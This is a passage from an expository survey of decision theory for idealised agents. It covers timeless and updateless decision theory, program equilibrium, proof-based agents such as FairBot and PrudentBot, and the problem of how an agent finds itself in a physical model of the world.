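The year after his post on lookup tables, Yudkowsky (2009) outlined a theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. It advises an agent to choose as if it were deciding the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation is run or simulated, rather than a single physical act.

Yudkowsky started from causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. By the usual rules for reading them, if you know everything about the causes of two events and neither event influences the other, learning about one tells you nothing more about the other. He imagined a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Even if you know the exact initial state of each machine, learning that the one on Mars shows 56,088 tells you that the one on Venus does too, although no signal has passed between them. He inferred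 that the graph lacks a node and added one for the unknown product, with arrows to both displays.

The agent's own choice gets a node of the same kind. To evaluate an option, the agent sets that node to the option, leaves everything upstream of it alone and works out what changes downstream. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises

Σₒ *U*(*o*) × P(*o* would result if this computation gave *a*),

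where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes and *U*(*o*) is the value of each.

A predictor differs from a medical condition in the direction of the causal arrows. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) replaces the smoking lesion with a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Of those who have the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% if they don't. Of those who lack it, 8% die if they chew gum and 11% if they don't. The gene is upstream of the decision, so the agent does not revise its probability of having the gene, and it chews gum. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is downstream of the computation the agent carries out, so the agent takes one box. It also cooperates with its twin.

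The answer therefore depends on how somebody draws the graph. Yudkowsky included both other runs of the agent's computation and different computations that depend on it. C is easy to place, because arrows lead from A's computation to the programmer's 16 runs and from those runs to C's entries. D is harder to place, because nobody ran A to make it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no complete method for drawing graphs in which computations are uncertainly correlated, or in which one computation reasons about another without simulating it.

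Yudkowsky also limited his claims to problems in which the payoff depends on the decision and not on the algorithm that reached it. A commenter gave a case outside that limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. You submit a program to play against timeless agents, who know which program you submitted. Each of them is as likely to meet another timeless agent as to meet your program. If your program follows causal decision theory, they expect (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. Your program defects and gets 6, whereas a timeless program would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was not meant for opponents who react to how a program decides.

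### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai avoided causal graphs by treating the world as a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes an agent with source code *S*, which receives an input *X* containing all its memories and observations and returns an output *Y*. A world program *P* calls *S* as a subroutine. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, every program that calls *S* with *X* receives *Y*, and the agent can trace what *P* does next. The agent may not know which world it is in, so it has a list of world programs ⟨*P*₁, *P*₂, …⟩ and a utility function over their possible execution histories. For each possible output, it estimates the probability of those histories, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

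Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging, in which an agent starts with $100 and a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, the world program calls *S* to determine whether the agent hands over the $100. On tails, it calls a function named Omega_Predict to forecast what *S* would have output on heads, and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that the agent would have paid. An agent that updates on seeing heads has no reason to pay, because it has ruled out the tails branch. Dai's agent never rules out that branch, which is why people call the theory updateless. If the forecast is reliable, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and refusing leaves it with $100 (our arithmetic).

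*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, records that Dai found a fault in this version and repaired it in February 2010. The fault is that agents that optimise one output at a time can fail to coordinate. For instance, suppose one copy of an agent receives the input 1 and another receives 2, and each earns $10 only if one says "left" and the other says "right". To choose the right word on receiving 1, the agent would have to know what it says on receiving 2. If it has no idea, the two words look equally good, and both copies may break the tie by saying "left" and earn nothing.

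In the repaired theory, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up its own input. Two of the four possible mappings in this case earn the money. Both copies break the tie between those two in the same way, so they select the same mapping and say different words. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions formally. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call choosing a whole mapping "policy selection" and treat it as one of two recent insights into decision theory. The other is logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a computation gave an output that it does not give.

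Policy selection takes a lot of computation. Program A would have to compare all 65,536 of its possible policies. For inputs of 300 bits, there are 2 raised to the power of 2³⁰⁰ mappings (our arithmetic).

### Finding the agent inside a world program

Counterfactual mugging contains an explicit call to *S* on heads, but on tails *S* is only an input to Omega_Predict, whose code Dai did not show. The agent has to work out that the forecast varies with its answer. Otherwise it treats the forecast as fixed, and paying appears to lose $50 on average instead of gaining $4,950 (our arithmetic). Dai assigned this inference to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies beliefs about what an output would imply, but he left how it works as an open problem.

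He did say what it should detect. If a world program calls a different subroutine *S*′ that always gives the same output as *S*, the agent's choice affects that program as well. This is the function criterion. Dai went further and included subroutines that agree with *S* on only some inputs, or that return only the first part of its output. The four programs of the box example show how much a world program might require of A:

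| What the world program contains | What A has to notice |
|---|---|
| A call to A's own code | a passage of text identical to its source code |
| Program B | two different calculations always give the same answer |
| Program C, with the 16 runs that filled it | each entry is a copied output of A |
| Program C alone, as 16 constants | the constants match outputs that A has yet to work out |
| Program D | comparing ranks gives A's answers on these inputs but not on all others |

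Searching for matching text finds only the exact copy. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. With 16 inputs, A could compare outputs one by one, but for its current input it would need the output it is still trying to choose. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) addresses the general case, in which the world program has no parameters and does not explicitly depend on the agent.

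C appears twice in the table because its treatment depends on where the world program begins. If the program includes the programmer's 16 runs, it includes 16 calls to A, so A can trace its influence to the entries. If the program begins after she has finished, it contains only constants. A can still believe that the relevant constant equals its own output, and so expect "both" in that row if it supposes that it takes both boxes. Dai seems to favour something like this. Nate Soares remarks on the same LessWrong page that Dai hopes to condition on the agent's output, as evidential decision theory does, using probabilities that cover unproved mathematical facts. On that approach, C and D would both count as long as A does not know what they return. But for $200,000 and 0.7, both return "one box". If A works out either result before it chooses, it can no longer suppose that it takes both boxes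 and that the other program still agrees with it, unless it has a rule for which known facts to set aside.

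## Programs that read each other's source code

An agent in Dai's theory has to work out for itself which parts of the world vary with its output. Game theorists had been studying an easier version of this problem, in which two programs play a game and each receives the other's source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

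In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. Suppose each player submits a program that chooses for her. Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get $1,000,000. A player who submits a different text faces a program that defects, so she gets at most $1,000. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

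Even a causal decision theorist can submit the cooperative program, because the text she submits causes the other program to cooperate or defect. Neither person needs to think that the other's program runs her own decision procedure. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome of any game in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on her. In this game that payoff is $1,000, so in one equilibrium the first player always cooperates, the second cooperates half the time, and they average $500,000 and $1,000,500 respectively (our arithmetic).

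### Why one renamed variable destroys cooperation

The programs compare only their text, so renaming a variable in one of them makes both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which has no effect on how a program runs. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, mentions an extra space, or one author writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". People are unlikely to write identical programs unless they can talk beforehand and agree on the text.

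Requiring identical text is much stricter than the function, structure or origin criterion. If somebody copies program A and renames a variable, the copy's text no longer matches A's, but the copy still meets the other three criteria because it gives the same outputs, has the same working parts and derives from A.

Filan noticed that a program that looks for its own text changes its policy when its text changes, because the opponent's text is its input. The original cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the renamed version, while the renamed version does the reverse. A programmer can avoid this by having the renamed version look for the original's text instead. The two programs then act alike against every opponent, but the original still defects against the renamed version, which cooperates with it and gets nothing.

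One could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but then people would have to identify every acceptable opponent in advance. Searching for telltale words is worse, since Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an early tournament contained the words other programs were searching for and defected anyway. Running the opponent to see what it does leads to an infinite regress if the opponent does the same. Later work avoids this regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents and respond identically to any two that behave identically. Oesterheld says that researchers still have no formal definition of the robustness they want, although most look for programs that respond to behaviour instead of text.

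### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so PA can express claims about what a program returns. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

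It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Both could cooperate, each having proved that the other does, or both could defect, neither having found a proof. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem states:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P is true for every P because whatever PA proves is true. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

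Barasz and colleagues give a proof for two FairBots with different texts. Let X be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and Y be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can then prove each of these steps:

1. □X → Y and □Y → X, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□X and □Y) → (X and Y), by combining the two parts of step 1.
3. □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
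4. □(X and Y) → (X and Y), from steps 2 and 3.
5. X and Y, by Löb's theorem.

Only the first step of the argument refers to the programs, and it uses the rule each one follows without mentioning its text. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still relies on this argument to explain cooperation between programs.

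The two FairBots cooperate because cooperation is the action that needs a proof under their rule. If each instead defected when it could prove that its opponent defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would show that both defect.

### How PrudentBot uses a third party

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gives up the extra $1,000 it could get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a fault. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker but didn't, so one can describe it as having cooperated, but nobody thinks she should repay it by going out and infecting her friends.

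Their program PrudentBot avoids this by applying two tests. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot passes both tests, but CooperateBot passes only the first. The table shows what each program in the left-hand column does against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
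|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, so showing that PA lacks a proof requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom. If it used PA alone for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

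Barasz and colleagues also proved that a program cannot provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot if it decides solely by what it can prove about the opponent's action towards it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. It can prove the same thing about both opponents, so it must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it has to consider how they would act against a third program, in a match that isn't taking place. Chalmers similarly required a computer's rules to hold for states that it never enters, but PrudentBot needs only facts about outputs.

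FairBot and PrudentBot are "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' actions. Such agents treat any two opponents alike if PA proves that the two act the same way against every program. This is close to the function criterion, except that the equivalence must be provable, not just true.

Programs that read text can still exploit the difference between equivalent programs. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it does whatever FairBot would do against that opponent. If an opponent cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, FairBot and the opponent get $1,000,000 each when they play each other. JustBot also cooperates with this opponent, but the opponent defects and JustBot gets nothing.

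Cooperation between such programs does not show that they run the same decision procedure. PrudentBot and FairBot treat CooperateBot differently, so their policies differ, but they still cooperate with each other because each only has to predict what the other will do.

### Agents that search for proofs about themselves

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev applied proof search to a single agent in 2010, building on updateless decision theory and on Nesov's ideas. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, he gave the agent its own source code and the source code of the world program, which calls the agent and calculates a payoff. The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements such as "if my output is 1, the payoff is 1,000,000". It then returns the output for which it has proved the highest payoff.

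In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. The agent can prove from the world program's code alone that taking one box implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box. Since the agent never takes both boxes, the second implication has a false premise, but the agent has not proved that the premise is false when it chooses. It can therefore compare outcomes that could not both happen, without first adopting a theory of what would have happened otherwise.

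Nesov then applied this method to a predictor that runs a different program with the same output as the agent. If the agent can prove this, it can derive "if I take both boxes, the opaque box is empty" and so recognise that the forecast varies with its choice. A rewritten copy therefore counts if the agent can prove that the copy gives the same output. In an earlier puzzle, *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev had asked whether a human-made program and an alien one could cooperate on this basis.

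It is easy to prove that the programs in the box example agree. The algebra that turns A's inequality into B's threshold proves that A and B agree for every sum and accuracy. For C and D, one can compare each program's answer with A's on each of the 16 inputs. PA can reproduce any finite calculation, so these checks are a proof. B, C and D therefore all count as equivalent to A on the 16 inputs, whatever their history.

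The algebra shows that A and B agree without revealing what either returns. But checking the rows of C or D reveals A's current answer before A chooses, the same difficulty that arose for Dai's approach.

The agent can avoid this with C if the world program includes the 16 runs that filled it, because the agent can then use the fact that the entries were copied to prove that they match. The proof-based approach doesn't require a shared origin, but a shared origin can provide a proof that doesn't determine what the agent chooses.

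### Valid proofs that lead to bad choices

Logicians call a conditional with a false premise vacuously true. An agent that has proved it will not take some action can therefore prove that the action would pay nothing, or that it would pay a billion dollars. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) calls such statements spurious counterfactuals and shows how they can mislead an agent that only has to choose between 5 and 10.

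Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* works through the case of an agent that gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. A separate program supplies the agent with proofs, and the agent acts on any valid proof that some action is best. Let Z be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and not taking action 1 pays at most 5". The separate program searches for a proof of Z.

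If Z is provable, the supplier finds the proof and the agent takes action 1. The first half of Z is then true because action 1 pays 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent took action 1. So if Z is provable, Z is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves Z by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate. The agent receives a valid proof and takes 5 instead of 10.

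Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. This is known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent could prove both a wrong payoff and the right one for an action, the contradiction would let it prove that it does not take the action. It would then take the action, making that conclusion false. If the axioms prove only truths, this cannot happen, so the agent never finds a wrong payoff.

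In Benson-Tilsen's model, where agents know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken (or an equivalent search order) is the only strategy that guarantees the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen still finds it unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. Slepnev's version also needs an oracle that reports whether any proof exists, however long, which no computer can implement.

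Under this rule, an agent can read a lookup table's correct prediction of its choice and still be unable to prove, before choosing, that the prediction is correct. Suppose an agent of this kind is in A's place, with $200,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 0.9, and reads the one entry of C that the predictor uses. If the entry is "one box", the world's code shows that one box is worth $900,000 on average and both are worth $1,100,000. The agent takes both, so the entry is wrong. If the entry is "both", the averages are $100,000 and $300,000 (our arithmetic). The agent again takes both, so the entry is right. It could not have proved this in advance, because the proof would have shown that it does not take one box, and under the rule it would then have taken one box.

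### Equalities that an agent cannot establish

Rice's theorem is a general obstacle to applying the function criterion. The theorem covers any property of the function a program computes, such as being A's policy, that holds for some programs and not for others. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether the property holds.

No program can always determine whether another program matches A. Given any program H, one can write a new program that runs H, ignores the result, and then gives A's answer. The new program matches A if H eventually stops, and never answers if H runs forever. A program that always recognised matches for A could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

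The theorem applies even when there are only 16 inputs, because a program may run forever on one of them. Every reliable method of proof therefore misses some programs that match A, so an agent that adopts the function criterion can't always tell which systems meet it. The theorem doesn't prevent the agent from recognising B, or from checking C and D, which always stop.

Real agents also have to stop searching for proofs at some point. Two copies of a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a given length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But two programs that compute the same function may require proofs of very different lengths. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out that an agent with finite resources may therefore be able to prove something about one program and not about its equivalent. Whether a program counts as running the agent's decision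 procedure then depends partly on how the program is written, which the search for proofs was meant to make irrelevant. A length limit can also favour the wrong proof. In Slepnev's example, if the world program performs a long calculation before paying 10, the intended proof becomes longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

PA cannot prove some true equalities between programs, however long the search. One example involves a program E that takes A's inputs and also a whole number *n*. E checks whether any of the first *n* proofs in PA ends in a contradiction. If none does, E gives A's answer, and otherwise it gives the opposite. If PA is consistent, E always agrees with A, and PA can prove this for any particular *n* by calculation. But it cannot prove the general statement that they agree for every *n*, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

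*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent whose choice depends on a fact of this kind. One action yields 5. The other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the agent takes it only if PA proves that taking it yields 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take the action and PA could verify that it did, so PA would prove its own consistency. Assuming PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent takes the action that yields 5, although the other would have yielded 10.

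### Degrees of similarity

Programs that search for proofs need the other program's full source code and a lot of computation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) proposes a less demanding arrangement. Two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are. The number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that both policies came from the same code base.

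The main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get *G* each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets *G* + 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference between the two policies is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each player's reported difference is 1/4 plus noise, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second cooperates half the time.

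If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose *G* is 3 and one player lowers her threshold to 3/4 in order to defect more often. She now cooperates half the time, but her opponent, who also sees a greater difference, cooperates only three-quarters of the time. Her average payoff is 3 × 3/4 + 1/2 = 2.75, down from 3. If *G* were 1.5, the same change would raise her payoff from 1.5 to 1.625 (our arithmetic). The paper proves that, with this kind of noise and *G* of at least 2, any pair of equal thresholds above 0 and up to the maximum noise is an equilibrium. Two policies that never cooperate are also an equilibrium.

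The main theorem is that a suitable difference score can support every outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff that the other could hold her to. A single number can therefore support the same outcomes as full access to source code. The proof is less impressive than the result, because it uses a score that is 0 if the opponent has submitted one particular policy and 1 otherwise, which brings back all-or-nothing matching. The theorem also allows lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other does so two-thirds of the time. A further theorem rules these out for the prisoner's dilemma and similar symmetric games if the score meets some natural conditions, such as being lowest for exact copies. The best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff.

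The researchers also tested whether machine-learning systems could find such equilibria. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies, the pairs found partly cooperative equilibria.

This leaves open what similarity is. A score based on thresholds compares how policies behave, and one based on a shared code base compares where they came from. Players can use either score without deciding whether the other policy runs their own decision procedure, because the policy a player submits affects the score her opponent sees.

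*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead assumes that a player who considers changing her strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability *b*. With the twins' payoffs, switching from cooperation to defection has an expected payoff of *b* × $1,000 + (1 − *b*) × $1,001,000. This is less than the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation whenever *b* is above 0.001 (our arithmetic), so even a faint resemblance is enough to sustain cooperation. The paper also gives a symmetric two-player game that has no equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1, so the method doesn't work for every game.

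An agent might also have to learn how similar the other players are to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by considering every computable environment. The extended agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. This lets them reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and cooperate in ways that are impossible for agents that treat their own policy as separate from the environment. They infer similarity from a model of the world that includes themselves, so nobody has to report a similarity score or share source code.

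## How an agent finds itself in a physical model of the world

Programs that play each other in a program equilibrium receive each other's source code, already separated from everything else. An agent's model of the physical world, by contrast, may consist of atoms, or of cells on a grid that change by fixed rules, and nothing in it is labelled as a program. Before the agent can work out which systems run its decision procedure, it needs a way to find programs in the model, including its own.

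### Why a physical model needs a bridge

From 2013 on, the writer Rob Bensinger discussed this difficulty in a series of posts and called it naturalised induction. *Naturalized Induction* defines the task as designing a method of reasoning that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about. Bensinger contrasts such a method with "Cartesian" reasoners, which assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment.

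The standard Cartesian example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can fully carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts whatever those programs produce next. If we picture it as a machine with separate input, working and output tapes, its data always arrive on the input tape, so it never has to work out which events in the world are its data.

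Suppose an agent sees one coloured field at a time, either cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next. It has seen CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. A Cartesian reasoner looks for short programs that print this sequence. Every group of four has begun with cyan and then yellow, so it will probably predict cyan next. A reasoner with a physical model instead describes a lamp, a light sensor and a circuit. It may be able to predict that a certain memory cell will hold a high voltage at noon, but it cannot work out which colour it will see from a description of the circuit alone, however detailed. It also needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a rule such as "I see cyan whenever that cell holds a high voltage". An agent that acts needs a similar rule for its outputs, such as one linking "turn left" to the movement of a particular motor.

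A bridge hypothesis can be wrong even if the physics is right. Suppose one rule ties seeing cyan to the sensor, and another ties it to the memory cell that the sensor feeds. The two rules make the same predictions as long as the wire between sensor and cell is intact. If the wire is cut, the first rule predicts that the agent will still see the lamp's colours, and the second predicts that it won't. Until then, the agent's observations cannot favour either rule, so any preference has to come from its prior, the weight it gave each hypothesis before it had any data.

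An ideal learner might form a bridge without being given one. Suppose a program can calculate *S*(*t*), the state of the universe at time *t*, and a function *f* finds the learner's hardware in that state and reads off the bits arriving there. Then *f*(*S*(*t*)) predicts the learner's input. AIXI's hypotheses would include the program combined with *f*, and *f* would be the bridge. But *f* finds only where inputs arrive, and doesn't identify the events that carry out the learner's reasoning or the other systems that would reason to the same choice.

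In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger considers whether an agent could eventually drop its bridge hypotheses. He finds it suspicious that a purely physical agent should always need to separate its sensations from its model of the world. If the agent came to understand itself and the world completely, perhaps its beliefs should just look like the world, with no separate bridging rule.

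A complete physical description of the world may not be enough for an agent to find itself in it. Suppose two identical machines run program A in two windowless rooms, one of which has a door painted red on the outside. A complete physical description of the building includes both machines and everything that happens inside them. Neither machine could use the description to work out which of the two it is, because everything it has observed fits both. Learning that it is behind the red door would give a machine new information, even though the description already includes the door and the machine behind it.

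### Why evidential and causal agents need one

According to Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction*, most decision theories depend on such a rule. He illustrates this with an agent that starts with five equally likely models of the world and then makes an observation. Two of the models contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes this observation. That leaves two models, each with a probability of one half. In one, the only agent that makes the observation then takes action 1. In the other, the only such agent takes action 2. An evidential agent therefore treats its choice as conclusive evidence about which world is real, and takes whichever action occurs in the better world.

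To get this far, the agent had to recognise "an agent making my observation" in models that list only physical states. That is easy if the world contains only rocks, but much harder if it contains something a little like the agent. Oesterheld traces the difficulty to a mismatch of types, because an observation is a number or a string of text, while a physical model contains things like atoms. He sets aside the separate question of whether a world becomes more probable when it contains more agents making the observation.

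He then gives two problems in which the choice depends on which systems the agent counts as instances of itself. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same aims sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates one unit of value, and agent 2's button destroys 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. If agent 2 is also an instance, you could be either of them. With even chances, pressing your button has an expected value of (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5, so even a causal agent would not press. It should press only if its chance of being agent 2 is below 1 in 51 (our arithmetic).

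If agent 2 is not an instance of you and you reason causally, you conclude that you must be agent 1, and you press. If you reason evidentially, you still refrain, provided the two agents' choices are strongly correlated, because your pressing would be evidence that both of you press, which has a total value of −49. Oesterheld points out that this is essentially Newcomb's problem for someone who may be the predictor's simulation, with pressing corresponding to taking both boxes.

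In One Button Per World, the evidential agent can no longer rely on correlation. Only one of two possible worlds is real, and each contains one agent with one button. The button in world 1 creates one unit of value and the button in world 2 destroys 50. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is too, pressing is again worth −24.5 with even chances, and both theories advise against it. If it is not, your own existence shows that world 2 is not real, so pressing is safe and both theories recommend it. In One Button Per Agent, the evidential agent could worry about a second agent that really existed and resembled it. Here, once it has decided that the agent in world 2 is not an instance of it, it gives world 2 a probability of zero, so the resemblance no longer matters.

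A comment under the essay recalls Stuart Armstrong's argument that it should not matter whether a predictor simulates you, so that you might be the simulation, or predicts you in some other way that leaves you sure you are not a simulation. The causal agent in One Button Per Agent conflicts with this, because whether it presses depends on whether it could be agent 2, even if agent 2 behaves identically in both cases. Someone who accepts Armstrong's argument can take this as a reason to distrust decision theories that need a bridge, whichever bridge is right.

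Oesterheld doubts that anyone will find the right rule for deciding which physical processes implement an algorithm. He suspects that a claim such as "this physical process implements this algorithm" cannot be objectively true or false, since there seems to be no way to test it. A commenter objected that decision theory could not then be objective either, because whether any agents exist would not be an objective fact. Oesterheld accepted a degree of relativism. He compared decision theories to priors, axioms and goals, which people use to justify other things but cannot themselves be justified. The commenter answered that a starting point can still be right or wrong about reality even if nobody can prove it. The commenter may be right, but this doesn't help an agent that has several candidate rules and no way to test them.

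### Identifying an agent by its outputs

One way round the problem is to look only at results. Oesterheld describes a rule under which a physical process implements a program to the extent that the process's results correlate with the program's output. He thought the rule was a step in the right direction but seemed wrong as an account of which systems an agent might be.

Oesterheld's main objection concerns systems that behave alike but work differently. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort divides the list, sorts the parts and combines them. Both methods return the same result for any list, yet Oesterheld says that they have very different "subjective experiences", a phrase he puts in quotation marks. If an agent wants to know which system it might be, a rule that doesn't distinguish between the two methods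 appears to leave something out.

Another objection is that correlation can't be captured in a single number. Suppose a predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 60% of those who take both. An agent choosing between the options needs both figures. Oesterheld suggests that requiring perfect correlation could avoid this problem, since a process would then either implement the program or not. The rule would then be close to the function criterion.

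The approach takes its usual name from the title of an essay that Oesterheld posted on his own site in October 2017. Treutlein (2017) shared it on the AI Alignment Forum the following month as *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. The name fits because a rule of this kind considers only what a system does. Block's objection to behaviourism therefore bears on the rule as a guide to which systems an agent could be, but much less as a guide to which events vary with the agent's choice.

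Any version of the rule must also specify which physical events count as outputs. To compare a robot with program A, the agent has to decide that one movement of the robot's arm means "one box" and another means "both". If it can choose these meanings freely, it can match A to a rock, much as Putnam did with his automaton. One remedy is to give less weight to readings that take longer to specify. This works well for agents with many possible inputs. To match a rock to an agent with 300-bit inputs, the reading would have to contain up to 2³⁰⁰ bits of the agent's answers. But A's whole policy fits into 16 bits, so a reading that contains all of A's answers is hardly longer than a legitimate one (our arithmetic), and the agent needs some other reason to exclude the rock.

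The rule's results for the box programs depend on what A knows. Suppose the clear box holds $200,000, the accuracy is 0.7, and A has not yet worked out its choice or looked up anyone else's. We derived the results below ourselves by applying the perfect-correlation version of the rule.

| Program in the predictor | What A knows about it | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| B | the algebra that connects it to A | yes |
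| C, copied from A's outputs | that a programmer copied it | yes |
| C, filled by coin tosses | only that coins filled it | no |
| C, filled by coin tosses | that coins filled it, and that all 16 entries match | yes |
| D | that it agrees with A on the 16 inputs | yes |

The two rows for the coin-toss table describe the same object, which starts to count once someone reliable tells A that the entries match. The rule therefore distinguishes a copied table from an accidental one only while A does not know about the match.

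In the version that doesn't require perfect correlation, partial knowledge has a partial effect. If A is 80% sure that a programmer copied the table and thinks that coins filled it otherwise, it expects the entry to match its output with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 (our arithmetic). This figure is sensible for forecasting what is in the opaque box, but it is an odd answer to whether A might be the table, because a message about coin tosses could then change A's view of what kind of thing it is.

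### An agent that stops looking for itself

If no bridge is satisfactory, an agent could try to do without one. Oesterheld proposes adding an imaginary copy of the agent to every model of the world. The copy is not physical and affects nothing. He calls it a logical zombie, or l-zombie, a term Benja Fallenstein introduced for a different purpose. The agent pretends to be certain that it is this copy, so it never has to decide whether a given world contains the agent. It then chooses as an evidential agent would, by considering what the copy's action indicates about the physical world.

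This agent doesn't press the button in One Button Per Agent, because its pressing would indicate that both physical agents press. It doesn't press in One Button Per World either, because it can never rule out world 2. Like updateless agents, it pays in counterfactual mugging. It still considers worlds without agents possible, but they have little influence on its choices because nothing in them correlates with what the copy does. Worlds with many closely correlated agents matter most. The agent therefore cares about every program that counts under the correlation rule, without having to claim that it might be any of them.

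The drawback is that the agent never learns anything from its own existence. Suppose world 2 obviously contains no implementation of the agent's decision theory. The agent still refuses to press because of that world, even though the existence of any agent like itself would rule it out. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive. He also remarks that the proposal is a very wrong answer to the bridge problem, because the agent identifies itself with a fiction and not with any of the real systems that run it. The agent also has the same trouble choosing between 5 and 10 as proof-searching agents do.

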